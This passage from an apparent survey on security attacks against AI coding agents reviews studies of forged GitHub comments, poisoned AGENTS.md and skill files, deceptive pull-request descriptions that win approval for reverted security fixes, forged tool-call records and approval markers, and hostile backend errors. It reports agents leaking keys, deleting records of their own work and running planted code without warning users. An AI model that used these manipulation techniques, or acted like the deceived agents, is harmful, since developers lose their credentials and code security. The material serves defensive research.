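| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% | 83.9% |

The JSON results are more relevant to coding agents because GitHub's tools can return comments in that format. Every model was vulnerable, and the differences between models are too small to mean much in a test of this size. Web pages were easier to forge because browsing agents do not escape the punctuation, so the attacker could use the real delimiters. Even without an attack, the models got about one JSON question in six wrong (last column).

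These percentages measure how often the model named the wrong author, not the chance that a forged comment will compromise a developer. In a real attack, the model would also have to decide to run the command. Choi and colleagues showed that the whole sequence can work in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but gave no success rate. By default, all three agents ask for approval before running a command, but this did not reliably prevent the attack.

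The problem extends beyond GitHub. The researchers also connected Claude Code to Slack, a workplace chat service, and an ordinary channel member could post a message that the agent attributed to the channel's administrator. A team whose agents take instructions from a chat channel would face much the same risk as a developer who relies on issue comments.

Choi and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before submitting the paper, and all three acknowledged the reports. The July 2026 paper does not describe any later fixes, so current versions of the three agents may behave differently.

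### Poisoning the files that agents obey

An attacker who can get text into an instruction file doesn't need to forge a name. The harness gives the model AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, as project guidance, so the attacker's text is effectively part of I, in Choi and colleagues' notation, before the agent starts work. The harness did supply the file as instructions, so the model has not misread it. The false premise is that someone responsible for the project wrote or approved every line.

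An outsider could get a line into the file through a pull request that a maintainer merges without much thought, or through a maintainer's stolen account. The user may even add the line for them. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) note in *Bad Memory* that developers widely share ready-made instruction files in public collections, and that anyone who pastes one into a project adopts every instruction in it. Developers also share skill files, which package instructions for a particular kind of task. *SkillGate* (2026) explains that an agent loads a skill when it judges the skill relevant and then treats the contents as authoritative.

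*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on such files. The researchers built a testing system called AIShellJack to attack GitHub Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They took five of Cursor's instruction files, called rule files, from a popular public collection, paired each with a real project, and added malicious text. The 314 versions of this text were based on 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. The researchers then asked the agent to tidy up the project's code and recorded which commands it ran.

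When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of trials, depending on the project. On one of the projects, Liu and colleagues also ran two models in both editors. Attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 76.8% and 41.1%. A model's resistance evidently depended a good deal on its harness.

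The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking, and they counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the intended command, even if the command achieved nothing. Many of the attacks also used commands a developer might normally run. In Cursor, the agent carried out 91.1% of the attacks that only gathered information about the machine or project, compared with 55.6% of those meant to send data out.

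Liu and colleagues then varied the wording in a smaller test with 20 of the attacks. Changing the user's request made little difference. At least 15 of the 20 succeeded under every version, even when the user asked for a different task and did not mention the rule file. Rewording the planted text sometimes had a much larger effect. The original text presented each command as a compulsory first step and gave a technical reason for it. When the researchers cut back this framing, one version succeeded once in 20 trials and another never did. So the agents ran commands mainly when the attacker had made them look like part of the job.

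*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a follow-up article by the AIShellJack team, calls this a fundamental architectural flaw because it appeared across programming languages, editors and models. That description fits the route by which the text reaches the model. The 2025 success rates may no longer hold, because results from newer studies are more mixed.

Gadgil and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted malicious rules in its files. One rule told the agent to add code to every new Python file that would print the user's private key, supposedly to help with a licence audit. Rules already in the files could influence both the current session and later ones, although the success rate varied considerably with the model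 and the attacker's goal. The researchers found it difficult to make an agent rewrite its own instruction files using outside text. This suggests that attackers can plant rules more easily through the people who merge or copy these files than through the agent itself.

The most recent study, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026), looked at code instead of commands. The researchers wrote instruction files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. For example, one file discouraged checking that a program stays within the memory set aside for it. They wrote a moderate and a forceful version for each of 12 types of security flaw, and gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and to OpenCode, another coding agent, with two other models.

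The malicious files had no consistent effect on code security. The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the version, and four of the six changes were improvements. The researchers also compared each piece of code written with a malicious file to code written for the same task without one. In 30 of the 204 pairs, only one piece of code was secure. The secure code was written without the file in 15 of those pairs and with it in the other 15, about what chance would produce. Each agent attempted each task once under each condition, so the study could have missed a small effect.

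The AIShellJack results are compatible with this because the two studies measured different things. An agent given a rule to run a command either runs it or doesn't. But a rule to write fewer checks conflicts with what the model has learned about writing C, and models sometimes write insecure code even without such a rule. Peng and colleagues found a similar contrast between the logging advice and advice that would introduce a well-known flaw.

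Santos de Moura and colleagues also checked whether the agents told the developer about the file. Claude Code mentioned it in about two thirds of its closing messages. In one case, it said it had left out extra checks because CLAUDE.md asked it to, and warned that malformed input could still cause a memory error. A developer who read that message would have known why the code was insecure. The other two models mentioned the file mainly in the reasoning they produce before answering, which a developer may never read.

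Recognising the attack did not reliably help either. In 18 sessions, a model's reasoning described the file as an attack. In three of these, the model wrote insecure code even though it had written secure code without the file. In two others, it wrote secure code with the file and insecure code without it. Only four of the 18 closing messages mentioned the file, so in most of these sessions the developer would not have learned that the agent had recognised the attack.

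Agents may extend similar trust to project files that contain no written guidance. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in test files. When the user asked agents to run the tests, they often ran the code without warning the user, apparently because they treated the files as part of the project's infrastructure and saw no need to audit them.

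## How can false records make an agent approve a bad change?

An agent reviewing a pull request can read every changed line. It also reads information that people and programs have added about the change, which researchers often call metadata. This includes the description, commit messages, code comments, reports from security tools, and notes that someone has already approved the work.

An agent may approve a bad change if it accepts a false record instead of looking at the code. A false record that the change has already been checked discourages the agent from doing the check that would expose it. Reviewers still have good reasons to use metadata. A description explains what a change is for, which may not be obvious from the code, and nobody has time to repeat every test and earlier review.

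### Telling a model that the code is safe

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first measured how far a plain statement about code could change a model's verdict on it. They took 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one, and asked six models whether each file was vulnerable. They worded the question in five ways. One was neutral, and the most reassuring asserted that the file was free of the type of vulnerability in question. The other three hinted that the file was safe or suggested that it had a bug.

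| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral question | Vulnerable files flagged, told the file is safe | Fixed files flagged, neutral question | Fixed files flagged, told the file is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
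| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The false assurance lowered detection in every model, although the drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant. But when asked the neutral question, five of the six models also flagged at least 88% of the fixed files. In a sample of 240 of these flags, about a quarter pointed to a real bug other than the one the developers had fixed. GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly everything when asked neutrally and nearly nothing when told the code was safe, so it barely distinguished vulnerable files from fixed ones in either case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more selective when told the code was safe, as its flagging rate fell 22 points on the vulnerable files and 41 on the fixed ones.

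The assurance therefore seems to have made the models less likely to report flaws in general, rather than hiding a particular flaw from them. It was also part of the question, where an outsider cannot normally write. A model has more reason to believe the person who sets its task than a stranger who submits code.

### Undoing real security fixes

Alexopoulos and colleagues copied the review systems of 20 open-source projects to find out what an outsider could achieve. Some use Claude Code to review pull requests, and the others use CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. The researchers picked 33 publicly known vulnerabilities that the projects had already fixed and submitted a pull request to undo each fix. The test favours the defender in one respect, because the project's history may contain the original fix and the reason for it.

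When the description listed only the changed files, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 pull requests. The researchers then added ready-made false claims, for example that an expert had written the code or that the change was correct. These claims helped the attacker in one of 264 tests, and did not help when the researchers repeated that review.

False claims could backfire. Claude Code accepted one change when its description was bland, but rejected it when the description promised a protection that the code was removing. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

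Arguments written for the specific change, and revised to answer the reviewer's objections, worked far better. The reviewers eventually approved all 17 pull requests in the Claude Code group and 15 of the 16 in the CodeRabbit group, or 32 of 33 in total. Four of those 32 had already passed with the bland description. Three of the four got through because of a bug in CodeRabbit's own system, and the other restored a vulnerability that affects only a configuration the project does not recommend. The tailored arguments reversed 28 of the 29 original rejections.

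The successful descriptions read like careful engineering. One, for a change that removed an access check, included an apparent mathematical proof that users could not see any more data than before. The reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. Another description contained the argument that a broken safeguard is worse than none because it creates false confidence. In one CodeRabbit case, the reviewer ran its own search but treated a comment mentioning a safeguard as evidence that the program used it.

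The only change that never passed restored a well-known way of executing external text as code. CodeRabbit flagged it in every round, whatever the description said. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with bad advice in bug reports, where models were hardest to mislead about dangers they recognised immediately.

The review agents did not always approve the same change again. When the researchers had each accepted pull request reviewed five more times, Claude Code accepted it in 76% of the reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. They approved the rejected changes, which had bland descriptions, in 4% and 8% of repeated reviews, respectively. An attacker may need only one approval, and can practice on a private copy for less than two dollars an attempt, then submit only the finished version to the project.

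These results come from models released in late 2025. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same model as the reviewer, which may have helped the attacks. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they expect that people would be suspicious of such pull requests. They also note that a project with human review, automated tests and other scanners would not depend on the agent alone. The danger is greatest for a project that merges whatever its agent approves.

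The researchers then tried to remove the bias by withholding text from the reviewer. Deleting the description restored the correct verdict in 16 of the 32 cases. Also deleting the commit messages and code comments restored it in 12 more. The remaining four were the changes that had passed with the bland description. The code alone therefore gave the reviewer enough evidence to reject the other 28, and the accompanying text had led it to approve them. But deleting the text also removes honest contributors' explanations, which the reviewer needs.

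### Why false comments sometimes have no effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Thornton wrote 100 code samples, each with one vulnerability, and prepared versions of each that differed only in their comments. Some versions had no comments or honest ones, while others had comments falsely claiming that a security team had audited the code or that a safeguard elsewhere made it safe.

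The false claims changed the detection rates of eight models by −5 to +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities when the code had no comments. More elaborate fakes, such as a full review record with named reviewers, were no more effective, although Thornton tried these on only 30 samples.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Thornton wrote the comments once, without adapting them to any model, and explicitly excluded attackers who revise their text after seeing how a reviewer responds. Ready-made claims of authority also failed against the review systems that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested, and their attacks succeeded because they adapted the text.

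The reviewers' tasks also differed. Thornton's models checked isolated samples for security flaws, all of which ordinary scanning tools could find. A reviewer of a real pull request has to consider style, correctness and security across a whole project. Thornton measured whether the model detected the vulnerability, while Alexopoulos and colleagues measured whether the agent recommended merging the change. An agent can notice a risk and still recommend merging if it accepts the contributor's explanation.

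In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) compared 15 kinds of false description. They also built 2,250 pull requests that undid real security fixes, and they had language models write a description to suit each change. The reviewing agents' instructions did not mention security, so any security concerns the agents raised were unprompted.

Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, first reviewed all the pull requests, and 1,062 (47%) were approved by at least one model. That figure reflects both the false descriptions and the small models' difficulty in spotting the flaws at all, so comparing the descriptions is more useful. Claims of earlier approval, invented bug fixes and fabricated expert reviews succeeded most often. Descriptions that presented the change as tidying up, or hid it in a long list of harmless work, mostly failed.

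A claim of prior approval helped the attacker against these small models, although similar claims had not helped in the Claude Code and CodeRabbit tests. The false claims probably helped here because the reviewers were weaker, nobody had told them to think about security, and the claims suited the particular change. The failure of crude claims against stronger reviewers is therefore little reassurance for a team that uses a cheap model with general instructions.

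Larger models' results on the 1,062 harder cases varied by type of flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave the security flaw as their reason for rejection more than 80% of the time when it was SQL injection or code injection. They did so 30% and 20% of the time, respectively, when it was use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. False descriptions are probably more effective when the reviewer cannot easily see the problem.

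### Reassurance from a security tool

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They report suspected problems, and some also report guarantees, such as that a number can never exceed a limit. Many teams now give these reports to a language model to help it judge the code. An agent has more reason to trust the project's own tool than a stranger's description, but tools make mistakes and their reports go out of date.

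Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models notice when a report is wrong. They built an analyser that writes short notes about risky operations in C and C++ functions, then falsified some of the notes to claim either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). A reader could refute either claim by looking at the function. For comparison, they gave the models true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes varied.

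False assurances lowered the detection rate of DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model on vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%. The model tended to repeat the claim that a check was present and move on. False alarms, however, raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%. When told that a check was missing, it tended to look for the check, find it and clear the code.

Accuracy alone can hide this effect, for the same reason that the framing test was hard to interpret. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move when it receives a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts toward the note's own claim:

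Δ_assurance = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ_alarm = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

A = Δ_assurance − Δ_alarm

P(safe | false assurance) is the share of functions the model classifies as safe when given a false assurance, and the other terms work the same way. The first line uses vulnerable functions and the second uses fixed ones. A is zero if both kinds of falsehood affect the model equally, and positive if false assurances affect it more.

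The researchers developed the measure on four model configurations and then applied it to seven new models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by 0.11, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. A averaged 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. In four of the seven models, a false assurance significantly reduced the share of vulnerabilities detected, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. Kimi K2.6 was an exception to the overall pattern because it flagged almost every function and neither kind of note influenced it much.

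The models' main problem seems to be that they don't check claims against the code. During its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim against the code in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified claims raised detection from 64% to 82% at first, but the gain shrank to seven points on a new set of functions and was no longer statistically significant. Checking the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted was more reliable. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus was half as large and could have been due to chance.

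Tool reports can still be useful. The most effective of the four defences Thornton tried was giving the model a static analysis tool's findings as hints, which raised detection to 96.9%. Those hints were warnings, and each sample contained a flaw that such tools could find. Liu and Gao found that true notes improved accuracy by only about two points. An agent can reasonably use a tool's warnings to decide where to look, but it should still read the code even if a tool has marked it as safe.

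Liu and Gao falsified the notes themselves, so their results do not show that an outsider could plant a false note. An attacker can instead try to fake a tool report. *ALIBI* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on vulnerability detectors through code comments, which Thornton also used. According to Liu and Gao, some of these comments contained fabricated tool reports, and separating the code from unverifiable comments protected the detectors better than telling the detectors to be suspicious.

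People have also tried to influence automated code checks outside the laboratory. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found on the company's platform in March 2026, that contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection system.

### A forged record of the agent's own work

In all of these reviews, the agent could see the real code, but Choi and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which the agent approves a change without reading it.

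Suppose a developer asks an agent to review a pull request and merge it if it is safe. The agent normally works in two steps. It uses one tool to fetch the description and another to fetch the changed code. In the attack, the description contains text that the model mistakes for the record of the second step, complete with a harmless-looking change. The following then happens:

1. The agent fetches the description, as usual.
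2. The model takes the attacker's text as evidence that the agent has already fetched the code.
3. The model reviews the harmless code in the forged record and finds nothing wrong with it.
4. The agent merges the real pull request, which contains different, malicious code.

This is an agent data injection, like the forged maintainer's comment, but the attacker forges the record of the agent's own actions instead of another person's name.

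Being better at finding vulnerabilities would not help the model here, because the code it reviews is not the code it merges. Deleting the contributor's description before the review would remove this forgery. The harness could also block a merge unless its own log shows that the agent fetched the code for that pull request. In this case, the log would contain only one tool call, although the model believed there were two.

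Choi and colleagues confirmed that the attack works on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but did not measure how often it succeeds against them. As with the forged comment, the agents' default approval requests did not reliably prevent it. A developer who opened the pull request on GitHub would see the real code, but would be doing part of the delegated work by hand. Choi and colleagues point out that the same technique could fake other results, such as a security check that never ran.

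### Forged verdicts and approval markers

An agent's verdict can become a record that other software relies on. For example, a triage agent may read a new issue and record in a few fields whether it is safe to process. An ordinary program then reads the fields and either stops the issue or passes it on. The program cannot determine why the agent gave a particular answer.

An attacker targeted such a gate with the hidden note in issue #7177 of Microsoft's agent-framework project, filed in July 2026. The note included a claim that somebody had already reviewed the issue and instructions for the triage agent to report specific values. The attacker used the real name of an output field, and Nakibly and Babo found that the project's gate checks those values. If the agent had complied, the gate would have worked as designed and admitted the issue. In eight of the 43 attacks they found in issues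 and pull requests, the attacker tried to forge an agent's verdict in some way.

The triage agent's job is to make the assessment itself. The attack relies on the false premise that an earlier review settles the question, so the agent need only copy down the result. If the project really did have an earlier review stage, that stage should send its result directly to the gate, never through the text of the issue under review.

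Attackers can also forge approval markers, which are among the hidden messages some projects use to coordinate their agents. Nakibly and Babo expect attackers to forge these markers first. If the software that reads a marker doesn't check who posted it, an attacker can post an approval without having to persuade a model that the code is sound.

Owners, members, collaborators and project leads wrote 94% of the coordination messages in the survey, and the projects' own bots and apps wrote another 3%. That makes it easy to assume that every marker is genuine. One project had a note that only a particular model may enter a review result, but a dishonest commenter can ignore that rule.

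Ordinary software, rather than a language model, reads at least 32 of the 47 approval markers in the survey. This makes the weakness more serious in one way, because a program that searches for a fixed phrase will accept an odd-looking approval that a model might flag. It also makes the weakness easier to fix, because a program can look up the account that posted a comment and reject markers from unauthorised accounts without judging whether the text is convincing.

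The risk is plausible, but no case is known so far. The agent-framework project was the only one in Nakibly and Babo's data with both attacks and its own coordination messages, and the forged note in issue #7177 used a format the attacker had invented. The researchers did not examine whether the ten projects with approval markers check who wrote them, so some or all may already do so. A project can guard against forged approvals by relying on GitHub's review records, which identify the reviewer's account, and treating any approval typed into a comment as unverified.

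## Why does the same false message work at one point in a task and fail at another?

A coding agent may ignore bad advice in a project document and then follow identical advice when a failing program returns it as an error. Whether an attack works therefore depends on where the agent encounters the message, what the user has asked for and what the agent has read before, as well as on the wording.

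Agents find it especially hard to ignore runtime feedback, such as test failures and service errors, because they need it to find out what went wrong. In the 0DIN demonstration, the misleading error came from a project the developer had downloaded. Such errors can also come from a running service that another team controls.

### Authority to report and authority to act

Companies often divide a software project among teams. One team may run the backend, the part of an application that stores data and answers requests, while another builds the pages customers see. A coding agent working for the second team has to send requests to the backend and read whatever comes back.

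*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what can happen when an attacker controls such a component. The attacker controls only the backend's replies. They cannot change the agent's instructions, model or files, or make the agent contact the backend.

The backend team has the authority to report on its own component, and usually knows best whether a request failed or a record is missing. It has no authority over the other team's machine, so it may not read that team's keys, install programs there or change file permissions. Suppose an error message reports a missing record and includes an instruction for the agent to send a private key to create the record. The backend team has the authority to report the missing record but not to demand the key, even though both arrive in the same message.

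The agent correctly identifies where the message came from, unlike in the case of the forged maintainer's comment, but misjudges what the sender is entitled to ask for. A correct label on the message would therefore not be enough to prevent the attack.

Fu and colleagues built a small to-do list application and asked agents to find out why a backend test was failing. The backend answered most requests normally, but a particular failure triggered an error containing false advice. The researchers tried to get the agents to take ten harmful actions, including sending out fake keys, installing the attacker's software and deleting records of their own work. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the action, for example if the exact fake key reached the attacker's server.

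### The same text in three places

To test the effect of placement, Fu and colleagues wrote one message for each of three actions: collecting information about the machine's user accounts, sending out an API key (a password that programs use), and loosening a file's permissions. They put the same text in a document about debugging, in a log about the current failure, or in an error the backend returned in response to the agent's own request. The user's task directed the agent to the document or log, so the text always entered the context. The researchers ran 15 trials for each action, so each percentage below is based on 45 trials.

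| Where the agent met the message | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log about the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error caused by the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The message asking for the API key never succeeded when it appeared in the document. In the log, it succeeded in at most 20.0% of trials with GPT-5.4-mini and 66.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the error, it succeeded in 93.3% of trials with both models.

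The differences are far too large to be chance, but they have more than one possible cause. The researchers wrote the text to look like output from a failed test. Such text is normal in an error message but out of place in a debugging document, so a model may discount it there. A real attacker would make the text read like ordinary documentation. Ding and colleagues' misleading READMEs read that way, and they often succeeded. The low figures for the debugging document therefore probably understate the danger of false documentation.

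An error is also harder to ignore than a line in a document, because an agent that ignores the error and keeps working may get the same message when it reruns the test.

### What commercial products resisted

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues delivered all ten attacks through errors. They tested five models on versions of the application in four programming languages, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The programming language made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable of the five models, with a success rate of 99.0%, and GPT-5.4-mini the least, with 86.3%.

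Those trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness. Codex and Claude Code resisted the attacks better on the Python version of the application, even though the researchers let both run without a person approving each action. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack success rate was 84.7% in mini-swe-agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 98.0% in mini-swe-agent and 58.7% in Claude Code.

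The improvement was uneven. Both products resisted every attempt to loosen file permissions or add the attacker's key to the list of authorized login keys. Claude Code never collected the account information, while Codex collected it in 13.3% of trials. But both collected the machine's network address and deleted records of the agent's work in every trial. Codex sent out the API key in 86.7% of trials and Claude Code in 53.3%.

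The products' refusals didn't match how much harm each action would do, since giving away an API key is usually worse than listing a machine's accounts. The three messages they resisted most contained explicit commands or other wording that looked security-sensitive. When Fu and colleagues reworded the same requests in more general terms, the attacks' success rates rose to between 33.3% and 73.3%, so at least part of the resistance depended on how dangerous the message looked. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with bad advice in bug reports.

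Fu and colleagues expect the attack to work beyond their to-do application, but they don't claim that these rates would hold in a real company. Access controls may keep the agent from getting the key, and a larger project may contain other evidence of what caused the failure.

### A component that can wait for the right moment

A document gives every reader the same text, but a running component can change its reply according to what the agent is doing. Fu and colleagues describe the attacker's component like this:

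B(x, s) = ordinary reply, if χ(x, s) = 0

B(x, s) = error + false advice, if χ(x, s) = 1

Here, x is the agent's request, s is what the component can observe about the state of the work, and χ is the trigger, which is 1 when the attacker's chosen conditions are met. Ordinary requests may not meet those conditions, so a developer who checked the backend with them might see nothing wrong.

The attacker can also make several demands in order. In one experiment, the backend first requested basic network details, then, once it had them, more information about the internal network, and finally credentials. All three models tested completed the whole sequence in all 15 trials.

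Another attack wasted the victim's money instead of stealing anything. The backend falsely presented repeated failures as a normal part of recovery, so the agent kept trying. In successful attacks with a target of 100 attempts, the agents used 12 million tokens on average, compared with about 6,000 for the normal task. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers usually charge for a model's work. The research harness had no limit on the number of steps, so a product with a limit could have stopped much earlier.

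The false advice could also spread beyond the first attack. Fu and colleagues got an agent to copy the message into a new test interface. A fresh agent then ran the interface, followed the message and made another copy. The copying continued through all five steps the researchers tried, with each of three models. The later agents had only the files that earlier agents left behind, not their conversations.

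### How the user's request changes the risk

In the *Beyond the Payload* experiment, Zhu and colleagues planted code in 20 real projects and varied what the user asked the agent to do. The code tried to send a system file to an outside server. Because they planted executable code rather than a false message, the experiment is better evidence of when agents run planted material than of why they believe a claim.

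The researchers combined four tasks, four wordings of the request and three sets of supplied guidance. They tested every combination on each project with two ways of placing the code, which made 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. They recorded whether the server received the file and whether the agent warned the user.

| Task | File with the planted code | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
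|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

The clearest comparison is between running tests and fixing a bug, because the planted code was in a test file in both tasks. The attack succeeded more than five times as often when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. (Zhu and colleagues report a 4.5-fold difference, but their detailed results imply 5.3.) The agent was no more vigilant when fixing bugs, since it warned the user in only 1.3% of those runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it had less reason to run the planted file.

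Test runs are harder to compare with project setup because the planted code was in different files. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the agent auditing configuration files but not test files. In one matched pair of runs on axios, a popular networking library, the agent noticed a suspicious installation step during setup and warned the user. When asked to run the tests, it read the altered test file and ran it without mentioning the planted code.

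The figures for runs without supplied guidance fit this explanation. During setup, the attack succeeded less often when the agent had read the altered file (37 of 140 runs) than when it had not (11 of 22). During testing, it succeeded more often when the agent had read the file (59 of 115) than when it had not (12 of 44). But this doesn't prove that the agent's purpose made the difference. The planted code may have been easier to notice in a configuration file, and an agent that opened the test file may also have been more likely to run it.

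The gap between testing and setup was also much smaller in some products. Without supplied guidance, the attack succeeded in 13.1% of testing runs and 12.2% of setup runs in OpenCode with GPT-5.4. In Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.2% and 7.6%. The attack succeeded less often during bug fixing than during testing in every combination of product and model.

### Short requests and security rules

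To vary the wording, Zhu and colleagues collected real requests from social media and grouped them into 15 styles. They used three of these styles and a plain baseline in the main experiment. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with plain requests, 20.5% with very short ones, 21.1% with vague, chatty ones and 26.5% with ones full of typos.

Only the reduction for very short requests was statistically significant on its own. After accounting for the task and supplied guidance, the odds of a successful attack with a very short request were 0.71 times the odds with a plain request. The 95% confidence interval was 0.51 to 0.98, so the effect could be substantial or almost zero. In Claude Code, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time with both plain and very short requests.

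*Beyond the Payload* gives two conflicting explanations for the reduction. One is that the agent explores the project more thoroughly when the request is vague, and so discovers the planted code. The other is that it does less work and never reaches the code. The evidence favours the second. In one example, the agent used 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six. Across the main experiment, very short requests did not increase warnings, and the agent completed 54.7% of tasks instead of 62.3%.

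Developers gain little by writing very short requests. The agent completed the task without leaking the file in 40.5% of runs with them and 42.5% of runs with plain requests.

Giving the agent guidance also had little effect on whether the file leaked. The attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs with no guidance, 25.5% with ordinary skill files and 22.3% when the researchers added explicit security rules. The rules increased warnings from about 10% of runs to 14.8%, but Zhu and colleagues found that the warnings often came too late to stop the code.

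### Truthful pages before a false requirement

A false message may also work better when it follows genuine help. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested websites whose first five pages give an agent useful instructions with results it can check. The sixth page falsely presents a harmful action as a necessary next step.

In one scenario, the user wants the agent to arrange a travel reimbursement, which the company's normal approval process would pay the next day. After five helpful pages, the website displays a false message that the agent must send a confirmation letter in the finance department's name to an outside address before a deadline. The agent can send the letter, and the request resembles ordinary paperwork, but neither the user nor the task requires it.

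Xu and colleagues created 56 such scenarios, mostly involving office and administrative work. They gave each coding agent up to two attempts and counted the attack as successful if either attempt caused the harm, so the rate for a single attempt could be lower. The attack succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios with Codex and GPT-5.5, 67.9% with ZCode and GLM-5.3-Flash, and 60.7% with QwenCode and Qwen3.7-Plus.

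The researchers also tried the final page without the five helpful ones. For comparison, they did the same with two existing attack methods. EIA adapts the false text to the surrounding page, and EVA refines it through trial and error.

| Final attack | Codex, no helpful pages | Codex, five helpful pages | ZCode, no helpful pages | ZCode, five helpful pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Con | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
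| EIA | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| EVA | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

Earlier help raised the success rate of all three methods, so the effect does not depend on one particular message. On Codex, however, the increase was far larger for the Long Con than for the other two, probably because the Long Con's final page continues the same job and presents its demand as the next step.

Xu and colleagues then kept the helpful pages but removed one persuasive feature at a time: an invented policy, an apparent shortcut, a warning about the cost of refusing, a deadline or official-looking branding. The attack's success rate on Codex fell from 85.7% to between 12.5% and 29.0%, depending on which feature was missing. On ZCode, it fell from 67.9% to between 41.0% and 54.0%.

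Five truthful pages were not enough on their own. Without the invented policy, the attack succeeded 12.5% of the time on Codex, half as often as when the complete final page appeared without the earlier pages. The features seem to have worked together, since removing any one eliminated most of the effect on Codex.

An attacker also needs the agent to find the website. Xu and colleagues put the helpful pages on the public web, but not the harmful final pages. ZCode found the intended site in 46 of the 56 scenarios and used its guidance in 43. This test shows that an agent will take help from an unfamiliar site, but not that the full attack would succeed on the public web with the harmful pages included.

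### Which explanation fits the evidence?

One explanation is that agents follow advice that seems relevant to their current problem. Fu and colleagues' placement test supports this, since a log about the current failure was much more effective than a general debugging document. But relevance cannot explain the whole difference, because the backend's error was more effective still, even though it concerned the same failure as the log.

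The agent may also give extra weight to a message that its own action produced. This is a reasonable habit, because an error that follows a request is usually related to that request. In the backend attack, the request did cause the reply, but the reply falsely claimed that a harmful action would fix the problem. Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, but the message's wording also suited an error better, and the error could reappear when the agent tried again. Returning the same text after a successful, unrelated request would help show whether the agent acts on the message because its own request caused it or because it has something to fix.

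The hostile backend succeeded without first giving a series of helpful instructions, so an attack doesn't have to earn trust. In *The Long Con on the Web*, earlier help did make agents more vulnerable, but all of it came from the same site and contributed to the same job. The agents may have relied on the site because its advice had worked, or they may have just been continuing a sequence of steps. Supplying the truthful pages from a different site would help distinguish these explanations. Xu and colleagues call the behaviour "trust-like" and acknowledge that they haven't established what happens inside the model.

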